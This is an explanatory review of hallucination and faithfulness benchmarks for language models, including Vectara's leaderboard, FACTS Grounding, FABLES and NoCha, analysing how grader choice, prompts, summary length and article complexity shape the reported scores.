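Vectara changed nearly everything about the test at once. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a summary of Vectara's page as of May 2026, also gives the range of article lengths and the version of the detector.

| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000, of which 831 counted | 7,731 |
| Length | Median 217 words | 50 to about 24,000 words (up to 32,000 tokens) |
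| Subjects | Mostly news | Ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Prompt | Summarise using only the passage | Also forbids inference and limits the length to 20% |
| Detector | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |
| Articles available to the public | Yes | No |

Vectara classifies about half the articles in the second collection as high-complexity texts. Its example, from a processor's reference manual, explains how the voltages on 16 pins determine the order in which the device tries different ways to start up. A summary of this passage can easily swap two pin numbers by mistake. Vectara's example of a low-complexity text is a first-person news article about panic attacks.

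Some models were run on both tests, so their rates can be compared. The second column comes from Vectara's announcement, which gives exact rates for only a few models.

| Model | First collection, August 2025 (%) | Second collection, late 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4 | Over 10 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 to 4.9, depending on effort | Over 10 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | Over 10 |

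The hallucination rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose at least fourfold between the two tests. Nobody retrained the model in that time, so the rise came from the change in the test. For the same reason, a 2026 model with a rate of 8% on the second collection may well be more faithful than a 2024 model with a rate of 2% on the first.

It is harder to say which of the changes raised the rates. Vectara found higher rates for high-complexity articles than for low-complexity ones, and generally for longer articles, so the articles are part of the reason. The stricter prompt and the new detector may have contributed too. HHEM-2.3 would raise every model's rate if it caught errors that HHEM-2.1 missed. Vectara has not published a test in which only one of these changed.

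The new collection separates models much better. With 7,731 articles, chance alone would move a rate of 10% by less than a percentage point in either direction. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, had the lowest rate among the models in Vectara's main chart. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6% and did not make the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and models from Mistral and IBM ranked near the top. In these results, a newer or more capable model was often less faithful than a cheaper one, by margins far too large to be due to chance. The launch results include no models from 2026.

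Vectara has an interest in high rates because it sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, which the announcement ends by recommending. The company also enters its own models, and its Mockingbird-2-Echo ranked fifth on the first collection with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but outsiders can't check them because both the articles and the current detector are private. Vectara has a good reason to keep the articles private, since anyone could download the first collection and the open version of HHEM, which is very similar to the leaderboard's own grader, and use them to train a model to do well on exactly those articles.

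### Whether reasoning causes hallucinations

Many of the models with high hallucination rates on the second collection are reasoning models. Vectara described a similar pattern early in 2025 in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, where four reasoning models all had higher rates than comparable models that answer directly.

| Answers directly | Rate (%) | Reasons first | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
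| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | o1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 |

One possible explanation is that a reasoning model draws conclusions from the article before it writes, and some of them end up in the summary. To test this, Vectara's researchers copied R1's reasoning for each article into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it for its summary. If the reasoning contained the unsupported material, V3's rate should have gone up, but it fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When they instead told V3 to think step by step, its rate fell to 1.5%.

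So R1's reasoning probably wasn't full of invented facts, or V3 was good at ignoring them. The experiment can't rule out that R1's reasoning training also changed how it writes summaries. Vectara suspects something like this but says it is only a guess.

The paired models in the table also differ in ways other than reasoning. Comparing one model at different settings is cleaner, and Ecosyste.ms lists several such comparisons for the first collection. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 4.9% at minimal effort and 1.4% at high effort, a difference too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 6.8% at low effort, 4.6% at its default setting and 5.1% at high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was about the same with reasoning off (4.4%) and on (4.5%). On short articles, more reasoning by the same model usually lowered the rate or left it about the same.

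The evidence from other collections is less consistent. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compares summaries GPT-4.1 wrote from a plain prompt with those it wrote after step-by-step reasoning, using eight collections that include news, research papers and books. AlignScore, one of the small detectors from the previous section, gave the plain summaries an average of 72.2 and the reasoned ones 60.9. But with reasoning, the score rose on four of the collections and fell on the other four, in several cases by more than 40 points. Because the changes were so large and went in both directions, the average depends heavily on which collections the researchers chose.

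Reasoning in itself therefore doesn't explain the high rates well. It may still do more harm on long and technical articles, which give a model more to draw conclusions from. Comparing one model at different effort settings on the second collection would test this.

### True additions that the detector counts as errors

Vectara's researchers also looked at what R1 had added to its summaries. One article consisted of little more than a statement that *Weekly Idol* is hosted by the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn. R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a South Korean television show, which is true but not in the text. When summarising an article about police finding plants in "an elaborate grow house", R1 called the plants cannabis. Another article gave worldwide case numbers for an unnamed disease as of 14 March, and R1 identified the disease as COVID-19.

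Articles this short contain almost nothing to leave out, so a model asked to summarise them can do little except rephrase the text or add background. R1's summaries averaged 77 words, which is longer than many of the articles.

To see how common such additions were, the researchers picked 50 articles at random from those where HHEM had passed one model's summary and failed the other's. Five people marked both summaries of each article and found hallucinations in 46 of R1's and 19 of V3's. Of these, 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were benign in FaithBench's sense (additions that a reader would accept). Without the benign cases, R1 had 13 and V3 had 12, so nearly all of R1's apparent disadvantage in this sample came from correct details.

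The sample is small and leaves out every article on which HHEM gave the two models the same verdict, so it can't show that R1 and V3 make the same number of serious errors overall. But it does suggest that the gap between 14.3% and 3.9% greatly exaggerates how often R1 would mislead someone.

The gap was much smaller with other graders. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* regraded the summaries using the FACTS Grounding method, with judge models working in pairs. The figures are hallucination rates in per cent.

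| Grader | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

All the graders rank R1 below V3. The order of the OpenAI models depends on the grader, with GPT-4o ahead under HHEM and o1 ahead under every pair of judges. By the judges' count, the two models differ by only about five summaries, so neither order is reliable. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat a one-point gap on the leaderboard as a real difference between models.

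Vectara supposed that R1 had produced many borderline summaries, with scores close to the 0.5 threshold, but its own statistics suggest that the summaries that failed scored well below it on average. R1's scores had a median of 0.91 and a mean of 0.82. If the summaries that passed averaged about 0.91, the 14.3% that failed must have averaged about 0.28, so HHEM evidently rated them as clearly unsupported. That fits with the human check, because a detector built to find anything that is not in the source should give a low score to a summary that adds "South Korean".

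In the same human check, Vectara found that HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries, while a judge model with simple instructions agreed on 14%. Vectara concludes that HHEM is the better grader. This is true if every addition is an error, which is how the annotators' labels were counted here. A reader who doesn't mind additions such as the fact that *Rio* is an animated film would prefer the judge model's more lenient standard, at least for R1.

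It is unclear whether this also explains the high rates on the second collection. Its prompt explicitly forbids additions, so a model that makes them is at fault in a way that R1 arguably was not. The articles are also longer, so models have less need to fill in background, and in a legal or medical text a plausible inference can be wrong.

### Longer summaries

A summary fails if any part of it fails, so longer summaries have more chances to fail. Suppose a model gets each claim wrong with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the others. The chance that a summary with *n* claims contains at least one error is

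1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*.

If each claim in a summary has an independent 0.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that the summary contains at least one unsupported claim is 4.9% for 10 claims, 11.8% for 25 and 39.4% for 100. A model whose summaries contain more claims can therefore have more than twice the hallucination rate of another model with the same error rate per claim.

This probably accounts for part of the rise between the two collections. Under the 20% limit, a summary of a 24,000-word article could be 4,800 words long, whereas the average summary in the first collection was usually between 60 and 110 words. Even a summary well under the limit will contain many more claims if it covers a long report than if it covers a short news story.

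Summary length is a poor explanation for the differences between models on the first collection. Ecosyste.ms lists an average of 107 words for Claude Opus 4.1 and 65 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a hallucination rate of 0.7%. If Claude had made errors at the same rate per word as Gemini, its rate would have been about 1.2%. Its actual rate was 4.2%, so length explains only about half a point of the 3.5-point difference.

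Several other pairs contradict the length explanation. R1's summaries were shorter than V3's but contained hallucinations far more often. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the average length rose from 77 to 139 words while the hallucination rate fell from 14.3% to 7.7%. GPT-5 wrote slightly longer summaries at high effort than at minimal effort, but its hallucination rate was less than a third as high. The shortest summaries in the table, averaging 21 words, came from Google's much older Flan-T5-large, which hallucinated in 18.3% of them.

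Length could matter more on the second collection, where summaries can differ by hundreds of words. Vectara publishes average summary lengths there too, which help in judging whether a model's higher rate could be due to longer summaries. A rate per claim would be fairer for comparing models, though the rate per summary still matters to readers who need an entirely correct summary.

### Hallucination rates without a document

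Another well-known leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", but it doesn't test summarisation. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no document and must either answer from memory or say that it doesn't know.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30 has a hallucination rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses were wrong.

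Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on this test, at 4%. When it didn't have the right answer, it nearly always declined to answer or gave a partial answer. That is a strength, but the rate doesn't measure how many questions a model answers correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and had a net score of 46, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it probably answered no more than half of the questions correctly.

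Gemini 4 Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience can't be compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% on Vectara's second collection, even though both are called hallucination rates. A model does well on AA-Omniscience by recognising what it doesn't know, whereas errors in a summary often come from adding outside knowledge to the source. Vectara's page for the first collection described its rate as a good indication of how truthful models are overall, but HHEM failed a summary by R1 for correctly saying that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean.

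## Answers confined to a supplied document: FACTS Grounding

People who give a model a document often want something other than a summary, such as an explanation, a comparison or a list of pros and cons. FACTS Grounding, which Google released in December 2024, tests whether models can meet such requests without adding anything from outside the document. Each of its 1,719 examples contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. Google calls a response "grounded" if the document supports everything in it, so the term means the same as "faithful".

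*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a document about a robot that cleans skyscraper windows. The user asks how such robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. A model will have read a lot about automation and jobs in training, but it must answer only from the document.

Most of the documents are about medicine, law, technology or finance. Roughly a third of the requests are to find facts, and another 30% are to find something and summarise it. Only about 12% are for a summary alone, sometimes in a particular format or in simpler language. The people who wrote the requests avoided anything that called for creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a low score should mean that a model added unsupported statements, not that the questions were too hard.

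Documents in FACTS Grounding can be up to 32,000 tokens long, but the average is 2,500 tokens, or just under 1,900 words. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about very long documents.

Google published 860 of the examples and kept 859 private. The score averages the two halves, so a model that gained ten points on the public half by training on it would gain five overall. The documents come from the web, and models may well have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues accept this but argue that the requests are new and that all the leading models have the same advantage. Familiarity may not be an advantage here, since a model that knows the subject has more outside knowledge that could end up in its answer.

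### Scoring in two steps

Suppose the document is the news item about the Harbour Museum and the request is "How will the closure affect visitors?" A model could reply, "The closure will make a difference to people who want to visit." The item supports this reply, so a judge that checked only faithfulness would give it full marks. A useful reply would mention the eight months and the café, but the model could get either detail wrong.

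Judge models first decide whether a response meets the request. If it doesn't, they disqualify it and count it as inaccurate. They then check whether the document supports every claim in the response, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate. Remarks that need no support, such as a greeting, don't count against it.

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses it marks accurate, and the final score is the average of the three. A response that passes with two judges and fails with the third therefore earns two thirds of a mark. A response is disqualified only if all three judges agree.

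This makes the first step a weak filter. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 human-labelled responses, and their published error rates imply that GPT-4o caught only about 19% of the inadequate ones. The three judges together can't have caught more than that, since a response was rejected only if GPT-4o also rated it inadequate. At this stage the judges are given the request and the response but not the document, because they matched the human labels better that way. As a result, they can detect that a reply is vague, but not that it leaves out the café.

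Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on faithfulness. Disqualification lowered scores by one to five points and changed which model ranked first at launch. Gemini 1.5 Flash had led with 85.8%, but fell to 82.9% after disqualifications, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash with 83.6%. Because the filter is weak, a model can probably still raise its score by saying little.

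### How the judges compared with people

To choose the instructions for the second step, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven versions with each judge on 402 responses that people had labelled as faithful or not. The wording mattered a great deal. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 95% of the unfaithful responses when it gave one verdict on the whole response, but did better when it had to classify each sentence and quote the evidence.

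Even with the best instructions for each judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the unfaithful responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and GPT-4o 32%. GPT-4o was the strictest, but it also failed 17% of the faithful responses, compared with 11% for Claude and 5% for Gemini. These percentages are rough because only about 60 of the responses were unfaithful. They probably also overstate the judges' accuracy a little, since the researchers chose the instructions using the same responses.

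### Whether judges favour their own family

Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), says the panel of judges is meant to offset any bias judges have towards models from their own family. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. But a model's responses might be better than the others', so comparing how different judges marked the same responses is more informative. The table shows launch scores after disqualification, in per cent, averaged over the public and private halves.

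| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.9 | 77.3 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 69.8 | 83.9 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 72.8 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| o1-preview | 69.0 | 51.2 | 64.8 | 61.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself second, while the other two judges ranked it fifth. GPT-4o ranked itself third, one or two places higher than the others did. But all three judges put one of Google's Flash models first, so Google's lead at launch didn't depend on having a Google judge. Averaging the judges' scores also reduces the bias. If one of the three judges adds about three points to its own family's score, the final score rises by about one point.

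Google writes the FACTS Grounding test, chooses the judges and competes on the leaderboard. Kaggle, which holds the private examples and runs the evaluations, is a Google subsidiary. In *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Hacks/Hackers, an organisation of journalists and technologists, credits Google with documenting its methods but calls for replication by researchers without ties to any AI company. Anyone can already repeat the test on the public half of the examples.

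### What changed in version 2

Google released a second version in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) calls it "extended", but the examples are the same. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) lists the main changes as new judges and slightly different marking instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three original judges.

The best score in the paper on the new version was 74.2%, more than nine points below the best score at launch. The new judges are much stricter, so the lower score is not evidence that models got worse. Cheng and colleagues ran the old and new judges on the same 320 responses, of which people had labelled 252 faithful and 68 unfaithful. Each judge used the instructions from its own version, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

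| Judge | Version | Unfaithful responses caught (of 68) | Faithful responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Share of all responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 | 64.1% |

Averaged over its judges, version 1 would score these responses at 85.9%, and version 2 would score the same responses nearly 16 points lower, at 70.3%. The score from the human labels is 78.8%, so on average the old judges were too lenient and the new ones are too strict.

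LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects results, lists 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently on version 1. On version 2 they scored 74.2% and 69.9%, which is 13.6 and 15.4 points lower. These drops are close to what the change of judges alone would produce, though the versions of the models may not be identical.

The wording of the judges' instructions had a large effect. As a judge, GPT-5 passed 88% of the 320 responses with the old instructions and 64% with the new ones. The choice of judge mattered too. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old instructions agreed with the human labels almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash with the new ones (64.9 against 65.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful responses), but it passed 87% of the responses, ten points more than Flash. A difference of 0.4 points in macro-F1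 therefore decided whether one of the benchmark's two judges would be lenient or strict. FACTS Grounding scores can be useful for ranking models within a version, but they shouldn't be read as the percentage of responses that are faithful.

Google and OpenAI each have one of the two judges on the new panel, while Anthropic and xAI, the developer of Grok, have none. Cheng and colleagues don't report how much the new judges favour models from their own families. If the difference is still about three points, Google's and OpenAI's models gain about a point and a half over the rest.

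### Scores since the launch

On version 1, the best score rose from 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 to 87.8% for the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview six months later. The table lists results on version 2 from December 2025, most with a margin of error of about two points.

| Developer | Score on FACTS Grounding, version 2 (%) |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 69.9; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 74.2; Gemini 3 Pro: 69.0 |
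| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 45.6; o3: 36.2; o4-mini: 29.3; GPT-5 mini: 58.3; GPT-5: 69.6; GPT-5.1: 50.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 56.1; Claude Opus 4.1: 54.8; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61.8; Claude Opus 4.5: 62.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 54.7; Grok 4 Fast: 43.1 |

Anthropic's models improved by six or seven points from one release to the next. Google's newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 5.2 points lower than its predecessor, a larger drop than the margins of error can easily explain. It also did badly on Vectara's second collection. The 12-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 is much too large to come from judge favouritism of the size found in version 1.

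OpenAI's scores vary the most. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.1 scored nearly 20 points lower than GPT-5. GPT-5.1 also did worse than GPT-5 on separate tests of memory and web search, and ran fewer searches per question. A lower reasoning setting could explain these results, but the results table doesn't list the settings.

OpenAI's early reasoning models did badly on both versions. At launch, o1-preview scored 17 points below GPT-4o, and all three judges ranked it well below. On version 2, o3 and o4-mini scored lower than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. Reasoning can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason and are near the top. The type of text may also matter, since o1 did no worse than GPT-4o when Vectara applied the FACTS method to short news summaries.

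### The overall FACTS score

Version 2 is one of four tests whose average is the headline "FACTS score". The other three test whether a model can answer factual questions from memory, answer them using web search, and answer questions about images. A model can therefore improve on the average while getting worse at staying within a document. Gemini 3 Pro's FACTS score was 68.8%, the highest of any model and 6.7 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though its grounding score fell. Large gains in memory and search outweighed the drop, and Google DeepMind's announcement of the results emphasised those gains.

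The average can also rank two models in the opposite order from their grounding scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 52.0% overall, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 51.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 led by 26 points on grounding but was much weaker at answering from memory. The overall score would badly mislead someone choosing a model to explain contracts.

### How much room is left

In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best grounding score, 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. This was 26 points above GPT-5.1's score and two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the December paper. The two-point lead is uncertain because the leaderboard and the paper may not match exactly. The newsletter's highest overall FACTS score is 67.7%, lower than the 68.8% that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached in the paper.

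Grounding scores for models from late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could not be found, so the benchmark can't yet show whether they are more faithful than GPT-5.2.

A score of 76.2% may leave little room for improvement. In the check on 320 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% of the responses people had labelled faithful, and GPT-5 passed 73%. If those rates hold for every model's responses, a model that never made an unsupported statement would score only about 78%. By the same calculation, the highest possible score on version 1 was about 89%, just above the 87.8% listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

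The judges' error rates can't be the same for every model, though. If they were, a model whose responses were all unfaithful would still score about 42%, because the judges miss so many errors. Yet o4-mini scored 29.3%, which is too low even if the judges disqualified a few of its responses. Some of the 69 "faithful" responses that GPT-5 failed may also contain an error that the annotators overlooked, in which case the highest possible score is above 78%. People would have to label a sample of the leading models' own responses to find out how close those models are to that maximum.

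## Summaries of books and large document collections

Someone can read the average FACTS Grounding document in under ten minutes and check a response against it. A novel takes many hours to read, and a claim in its summary may depend on the whole book. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study in which people checked the faithfulness of book summaries by language models. In one summary, a model described a novel as non-linear, full of flashbacks and switches between alternate worlds. No single passage could show whether this was true, but a person who had read the book knew that the story is told largely in order.

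Finding readers is easier for famous books, but models may already know them, as with the stories in NarrativeQA. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised well-known books both from the full text and from memory. Judge models usually preferred the summaries based on the text, but often preferred those from memory for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others.

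### When the text doesn't fit in the context window

Hierarchical merging is the usual method for a text that is too long to summarise in one pass. A program cuts the book into chunks, and the model summarises each one, then repeatedly merges neighbouring summaries until one is left. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a novel of 121,000 tokens (the average in *FABLES*) starts as about 60 summaries.

Errors can enter at each step. A model that sees only one chunk may misidentify a character called only "the doctor" there, or drop a detail that looks trivial in that chunk but explains the ending. When it merges the summaries it no longer has the book, so it can't correct earlier mistakes, and it may put events in the wrong order. Readers in *FABLES* complained about chronology in 46% to 62% of the summaries from three models that used 2,048-token chunks. For two other models, which used chunks of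 100,000 tokens or more, the figures were 33% and 36%, though chunk size may not explain the whole difference because the models also differed.

One remedy is to reintroduce source passages during merging. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) found that this gives better coverage when the model also keeps the intermediate summaries. With the passages alone, the final summary can become too specific and miss broader points.

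Larger context windows make merging unnecessary for many texts, but not every product uses them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested tools that journalists might use, giving them a collection of up to 300 documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro took in the whole collection at once, about 923,000 tokens. ChatGPT and NotebookLM only retrieved passages, so their summaries would leave out anything the search missed.

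### FABLES

Kim's team recruited 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024, which models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models summarised 26 of these books by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence where they could. They also commented on each summary as a whole. Checking all five summaries of a book took about 11 hours, and the annotations cost $5,200.

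| Model | Tokens per chunk | Claims per summary | Claims marked faithful (%) | Summaries criticised for omissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 22.9 | 90.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 21.7 | 77.6 | 80.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 23.2 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 27.5 | 68.7 | 65.4 |

Only five summaries had every claim marked faithful. About 96% would have failed under the rule used on Vectara's leaderboard, where a single doubtful claim makes a summary fail. This is partly because longer summaries have more chances to contain an error. The share of faithful claims is more informative here because it separates Claude 3 Opus from Mixtral.

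Many of the errors concerned characters' motives and circumstances. In one summary, a man's father pressures him to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to get his son his dream job. Models also sometimes confused characters with people named in the author's biography or dedications at the back of the book.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could replace the readers, using 723 claims, 69 of them unfaithful, from seven of the books. Claude 3 Opus did best at finding the unfaithful claims, with an F1 of 0.58 when it had the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book and 0.25 with five retrieved passages. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.17, so retrieval helped little.

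Newer models may well be better judges, but repeating the study would still mean paying readers to check new summaries. It is unknown how the faithfulness of book-length summaries has changed since these models of early 2024. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses a more automated test, in which a model checks summaries of excerpts from novels sentence by sentence. This needs no human readers, but an excerpt isn't enough to check claims about the whole book.

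### NoCha

Several of the same researchers then built NoCha, a benchmark that tests whether models can check claims about a book (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, *One Thousand and One Pairs*, 2024). Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, nearly all from 2023 or 2024. The claims in each pair are almost identical, but one is true and the other false. A model gets the whole book and one claim at a time, and earns credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly.

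An example on NoCha's website concerns a character called Nusis and a "reagents key" from a wooden chest. The true claim is that she can't work out which kind of portal the key opens, and the false claim is that she can. Later in the book, the object turns out to be the cure for a poison, not a key. A model that finds the scene with the key but misses this revelation might judge either claim wrongly.

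The scoring rule reduces the benefit of lucky guesses. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right, and a model that calls every claim true gets half the claims right but no pairs. This may help explain why all the open models scored below 25%. GPT-4o led with 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. Each model was scored only on the books it could process, but GPT-4o still led, with 58.2%, on 354 pairs that the main commercial models shared.

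Human readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97.4%, but that figure is for single claims, while the models had to get both claims in a pair right. If the 152 claims formed 76 pairs, the four disagreements would affect at most four pairs. People would then score at least 72 out of 76, or about 95%, which is still far above the models.

Karpinska and colleagues had annotators examine how much of a book each of 121 pairs depends on. They judged that 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book, 39.7% needed one longer passage and 12.4% needed only a sentence or two. Models averaged 41.6% on the whole-book pairs and 59.8% on those needing only a sentence or two. The second average comes from only about 15 pairs, but it is far below the near-perfect scores on needle tests, so finding the right sentence was not the only difficulty. Giving GPT-4o 50 retrieved excerpts instead of the book lowered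 its score on the shared pairs from 58.2% to 51.0%.

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the best score by February 2025 was 67.4%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. That is more than 11 points above GPT-4o, which fits the gains that reasoning models made on LongBench v2. The comparison with GPT-4o is not exact, because the questions may differ. An unofficial copy of the benchmark's site, *Genie Lamp A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, mentions 164 extra pairs from 13 more books in November 2024.

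The trend on NoCha since o1-preview is unknown. Even a high score from a late-2026 model on the original novels would be hard to interpret. The researchers keep most of the claims private, but the novels are published and no longer new, so the model may have been trained on them.

New claims about new books are expensive, at about $1.70 each. Pham and colleagues tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. Only 26.9% of a sample of its claims were free of faults such as wrong labels, duplicates or citations of the wrong chapter when it worked from the full text of a book. The figure was 83.3% when it worked from chapter outlines and a summary.

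Claims written from outlines seem to make an easier test, though. After training on such claims, a small Llama model scored 76.0% on new ones but only 32.2% on NoCha. Some of that gap must come from training on the same style of claim, but Pham and colleagues also note that human readers ask about small details that outlines leave out.

### Omission and coverage

NoCha and the claim-level scores in *FABLES* test whether statements about a book are correct. Neither penalises a summary for what is missing, and under the marking guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence can be consistent with its source even if it omits details. A fully faithful summary can therefore leave out the main finding, which could be dangerous in a clinical note.

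Coverage is the share of the source's key points that a summary includes. Suppose the Harbour Museum's annual report has ten key points, the most important being that the museum will run out of money next year. A short summary correctly gives three others: the visitor numbers, a new exhibition and the roof repairs. A fuller summary makes nine statements. Eight correctly give key points, including the warning about money, but the ninth gives the cost of the roof as €3 million instead of €2 million.

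| Measure | Short summary | Fuller summary | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely faithful | Yes | No | Short |
| Statements supported | 3 of 3 (100%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | Short |
| Coverage | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | Fuller |
| F1 of support and coverage | 46% | 84% | Fuller |

A leaderboard that reports only hallucination rates would rank the short summary higher, even though it does not reveal the museum's crisis. Most readers would be better off with the other summary, but a builder bidding for the roof contract might prefer the short one. Neither percentage reflects that some points and some errors matter more than others.

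*FABLES* found a reversal of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo's claims were faithful more often than Mixtral's (77.6% against 68.7%), but readers criticised 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's 26 summaries for omissions and only 17 of Mixtral's. The difference of four summaries is small, and the readers were commenting freely rather than checking for a list of key points. Mixtral's summaries also contained about six more claims on average, so they had room to cover more.

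A model doesn't have to give up coverage to be faithful, however. Claude 3 Opus had both the most faithful claims and the fewest complaints about omissions, and its summaries contained fewer claims than Mixtral's. But at least a fifth of its summaries gave too much space to the end of the book at the expense of the beginning.

Measuring coverage also requires someone to decide what the key points are, and a novel may have no agreed list. *Attention Flows* (2026) collected 5,400 summaries of 150 novels from nine models and found only marginal overlap with Wikipedia's summaries of the same books. The models may have missed what matters, or two reasonable summaries of a long novel may just choose different events.

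### Summary of a Haystack

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) used models to create the test documents. For each topic, the models invented specific facts, called insights, and wrote about 100 conversations or news articles containing chosen combinations of them. Each insight appears in several documents. Because the insights were planted, the researchers know what a good summary should contain and which documents support it, without anyone having to read some 93,000 tokens.

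There are ten such collections and 92 tasks. In each task, the model must write a specified number of bullet points about one subtopic, such as how a group of students deal with exam stress, and cite the documents that support each point. GPT-4o scores each expected insight 100 for full coverage, 50 for partial coverage or 0 for none, and the average is the coverage score. The citation score is the average F1 of the cited documents, counting only insights that the summary covered.

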